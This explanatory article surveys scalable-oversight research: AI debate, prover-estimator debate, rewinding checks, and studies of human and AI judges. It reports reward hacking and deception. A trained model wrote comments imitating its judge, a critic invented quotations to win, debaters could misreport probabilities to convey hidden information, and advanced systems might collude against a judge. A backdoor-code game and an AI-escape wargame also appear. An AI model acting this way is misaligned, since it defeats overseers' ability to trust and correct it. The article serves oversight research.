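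In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that letting the two sides reply to each other helped no more than a single critique.

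### Debate on a chess position

A judge may be unable to confirm a critique of a long argument, so decomposition breaks the question into smaller ones until each is easy to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the change, and another claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes one call to a software library, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

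In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei turned this idea into a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the one that a judge picks as the winner earns the reward. This could save the judge a lot of work.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on a4, a rook on e3, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8, and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h6. Alice claims that White's queen can safely take the pawn on a7. Bob claims that taking it loses the game.

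1. Bob names Black's reply, which is to move the rook to d1 with check. The queen had guarded that square until it took the pawn.
2. Alice has only one legal answer, which is to block the check by moving White's rook to e1.
3. Bob has Black's rook capture on e1, and it is checkmate.

The judge only had to confirm that White's king couldn't escape. Black had 20 legal replies to the capture, and White would have had more than 30 answers to most of them, but the judge looked at only one line. If the capture had been safe, Alice would have had a good answer to any reply Bob named.

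The saving grows with the length of the line. An amateur checking a mate in five alone may face 810,000 lines. In a debate, the judge follows only nine half-moves, because the opponent chooses one reply at each turn. Irving and colleagues proved that, in principle, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

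The verdict's accuracy depends on how well the debaters argue. If Bob had overlooked the rook check, Alice would have won with a false claim. Training should make this rarer, because each side gets more reward for finding the other's mistakes.

A quiet king move is still hard to judge, because the debaters may argue over a line of twenty moves and reach a position where the amateur judge can't tell who is better. Debate helps if every dispute can end in something the judge can see, such as checkmate or a lost queen.

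### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob has to know which small question to dispute, even when the judge could settle every one. Alice can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither debater can find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers, following Barnes (2020).

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob points to the range containing 83, Alice splits it further, and soon the range is small enough for the judge to check by division.

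Bob can quickly test a number hundreds of digits long and show that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. He knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false and can only guess which. If she splits the range he chooses into ten again, and then once more, his chance of guessing right every time is one in 1,000. Alice usually wins, although both debaters know that her claim is false.

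A judge can't reject every argument that might hide a flaw, because a sound argument with equally difficult steps would look the same. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose without prompting in earlier experiments. One remedy is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, but this loses much of the efficiency of focusing on one branch.

### Paying for a better estimate

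Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published another solution, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025. In it, Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, states whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
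4. Alice picks one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. She then splits that subclaim in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last, very small claim.

Alice's reward in the final round is:

reward = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. The verdict is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, the verdict comes instead from Bob's own probabilities for the new subclaims, so Alice can gain if he contradicts himself. The rewards in those rounds are also smaller, and grow by a constant factor from each round to the next. So if Bob lies for several rounds, an honest Alice can win back more than she has lost once Bob or the person at the end gives a true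 answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how probable Bob considers her answer.

Now suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. Bob can also consistently maintain that her overall claim is false, because it requires all ten subclaims to be true.

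The main theorem covers both kinds of prover. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to small doubts. The protocol also uses ρ as the factor by which rewards grow each round. If Alice answers correctly with probability c, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most:

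c/ρ^(d+1) + η

The extra term η shrinks as Bob does more computing. Alice therefore can't earn much more than an honest prover's guaranteed reward, and she needs to be right nearly all the time to earn that much. Developers could tell from her average reward whether training had worked.

The guarantee for an honest prover requires that Alice know the answers to all the subclaims that might come up and that her argument be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if doubts of at most ε about each subclaim create a doubt of at most ρε about the conclusion. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4.

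An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is more fragile, because a 1 percent doubt about each can add up to a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. Here ρ is 10. With two levels of splitting, the guaranteed reward is 1/64 for ρ = 4 but only 1/1,000 for ρ = 10. A long mathematical proof in which every step matters is therefore a hard case. Bob can also defeat a correct argument that is too unstable, so the method may reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

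The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into very few parts. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The result is mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't train any models with the protocol.

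### Fewer human judgements

Debate relies on at least one debater arguing for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by using developers' ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. A checker asks the model about one part of its work, restores the saved state and asks about another part. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because it has no memory of that question. The method fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

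The October 2026 protocol applies to computations that use many human judgements but would still give the right result if a small share of them were wrong. Suppose the model claims what people would judge in each case, and the result can be wrong only if more than 5 percent of these claims are false. If the result is wrong, checking 59 claims at random will expose at least one false claim about 95 percent of the time, whether the computation uses a thousand judgements or a million. The rest of the protocol checks that the model combined the judgements correctly.

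In a small test, checking took a median of about 76 judgements, while the largest computation used 67 million. The chance of accepting a wrong result was at most one in a trillion. These figures suggest that about 30 percent of the judgements would have had to be wrong to change the result, which makes this a very easy case for random checks. They save very little work when one false step ruins the result, as in a proof. The judge in the test was also a program that classifies images of digits, not a person.

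People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person performs the check incorrectly, so someone has to measure both rates for each use.

A debate that reaches a correct verdict may still do harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with any of several true arguments, so it can choose which facts to present, in what order, and how to frame them. For instance, a debater could correctly defend a program while choosing examples that give the judge a bad opinion of a competing product.

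Holland and colleagues analyse a form of debate in which one side reports many probabilities and small inaccuracies don't affect who wins. By slightly misreporting these probabilities, the debater can convey information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose also checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which reduces the opportunity to do this but gives the judge more work. In their September 2026 argument, they show what the rules permit but give no evidence that current models do this.

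### Do judges reach better verdicts?

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both on nine sets of questions, using weaker language models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

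A harder test is to compare debate with having the judge answer the question alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but letting the judge read the article worked better still. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, as in mathematics or logic, debate brought little or no benefit. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate, while the weakest judge and a judge as capable as the debaters both did worse.

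The results were more encouraging when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent, as in debate, made the judge much better at noticing a wrong choice but also led it to reject some right ones.

Tests with human judges are rarer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had 507 people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a true and a false statement, and each person chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The p-value in the table is roughly the chance of seeing a change that large if the method had no effect.

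| What people read or took part in | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A conversation with a single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate, with several judges and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, while a single advocate did not. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support this. The judges' final accuracy is also modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 92 judges, which would give the 57.6 percent a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would often reward false statements.

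AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

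### Training with an opponent

All of these tests used debaters that had not been trained to win the judge's approval, but a weak judge does the most harm during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, another Google DeepMind team, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, while in the other it also saw a critique by the model being trained, which received a higher reward for the critique when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers during training.

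Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy reached a peak and then fell. The model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge, and did so in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters on tasks with no known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

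The peak was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7 percent) than without one (72.6 percent). Training on correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Some prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode those instructions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solution's author reply undid much of the damage. The researchers think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules of the debate prevent it.

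### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of success falls as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get something past the guard. They rated each language model separately in the two roles, then used the Elo formula from chess to convert the difference between the guard's and the opponent's ratings into the guard's chance of winning.

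They then related these ratings to a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, which measures how often people prefer its answers. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more general ability no longer helps. Oversight gets easier as models improve if the guards' line is steeper than the opponents'. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not more successful deceivers. In a game about hidden malicious code, opponents gained more from general ability than guards did.

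A guard could also oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose guards have an advantage of 600 points over equally capable opponents, and both improve at the same rate. Bridging a gap of 400 points then succeeds 76 percent of the time in one stage, 83 percent in two stages of 200 points, and 80 percent in four stages of 100 points. Four stages do worse than two because there are more chances to fail.

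The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general rating.

| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger opponents. Debate's rate of 51.7 percent is much higher than the others, but it may be barely better than guessing. Engels and colleagues based that game on the 2024 Google DeepMind study, in which the judge chose between two answers. If their judge did the same, guessing would succeed half the time. The games are also simplified. They assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and the researchers acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the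 judge.

### Combining assistance with rewards for truthfulness

AI assistance can provide more checked answers for training a model to be truthful. In chess, an amateur can already label the endgames that tablebases cover. With two engines debating, the amateur could also label middlegames in which one engine can name a line that ends in checkmate or wins a queen. A model trained to answer truthfully about all these positions would still have to generalise to quiet middlegame moves, but that is a smaller step than generalising from endgames alone.

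The extra labels help only if they are correct. If long critiques reliably mislead the judge, the model can learn to simulate the assisted judge rather than answer truthfully. Developers might do better to keep only the verdicts based on something the judge can confirm, such as a checkmate or a failed test, even if that leaves fewer labels.

Rewarding truthfulness could in turn improve the assistants. In their training study, Kenton and colleagues also used correct answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. People could skip the judge and accept the accurate critic's verdict, but on problems without known answers they would have to trust the critic to be honest.

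Debate tries to avoid this by rewarding each side for exposing the other, so neither has to be honest by nature. That incentive works only when the debaters expect somebody to reward the winner. If they can tell that a debate won't be scored, they are as free to be dishonest as a model whose answer nobody will check. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers can run that test only on questions with known answers, so they would still have to assume that the critic behaves the same way on the rest.
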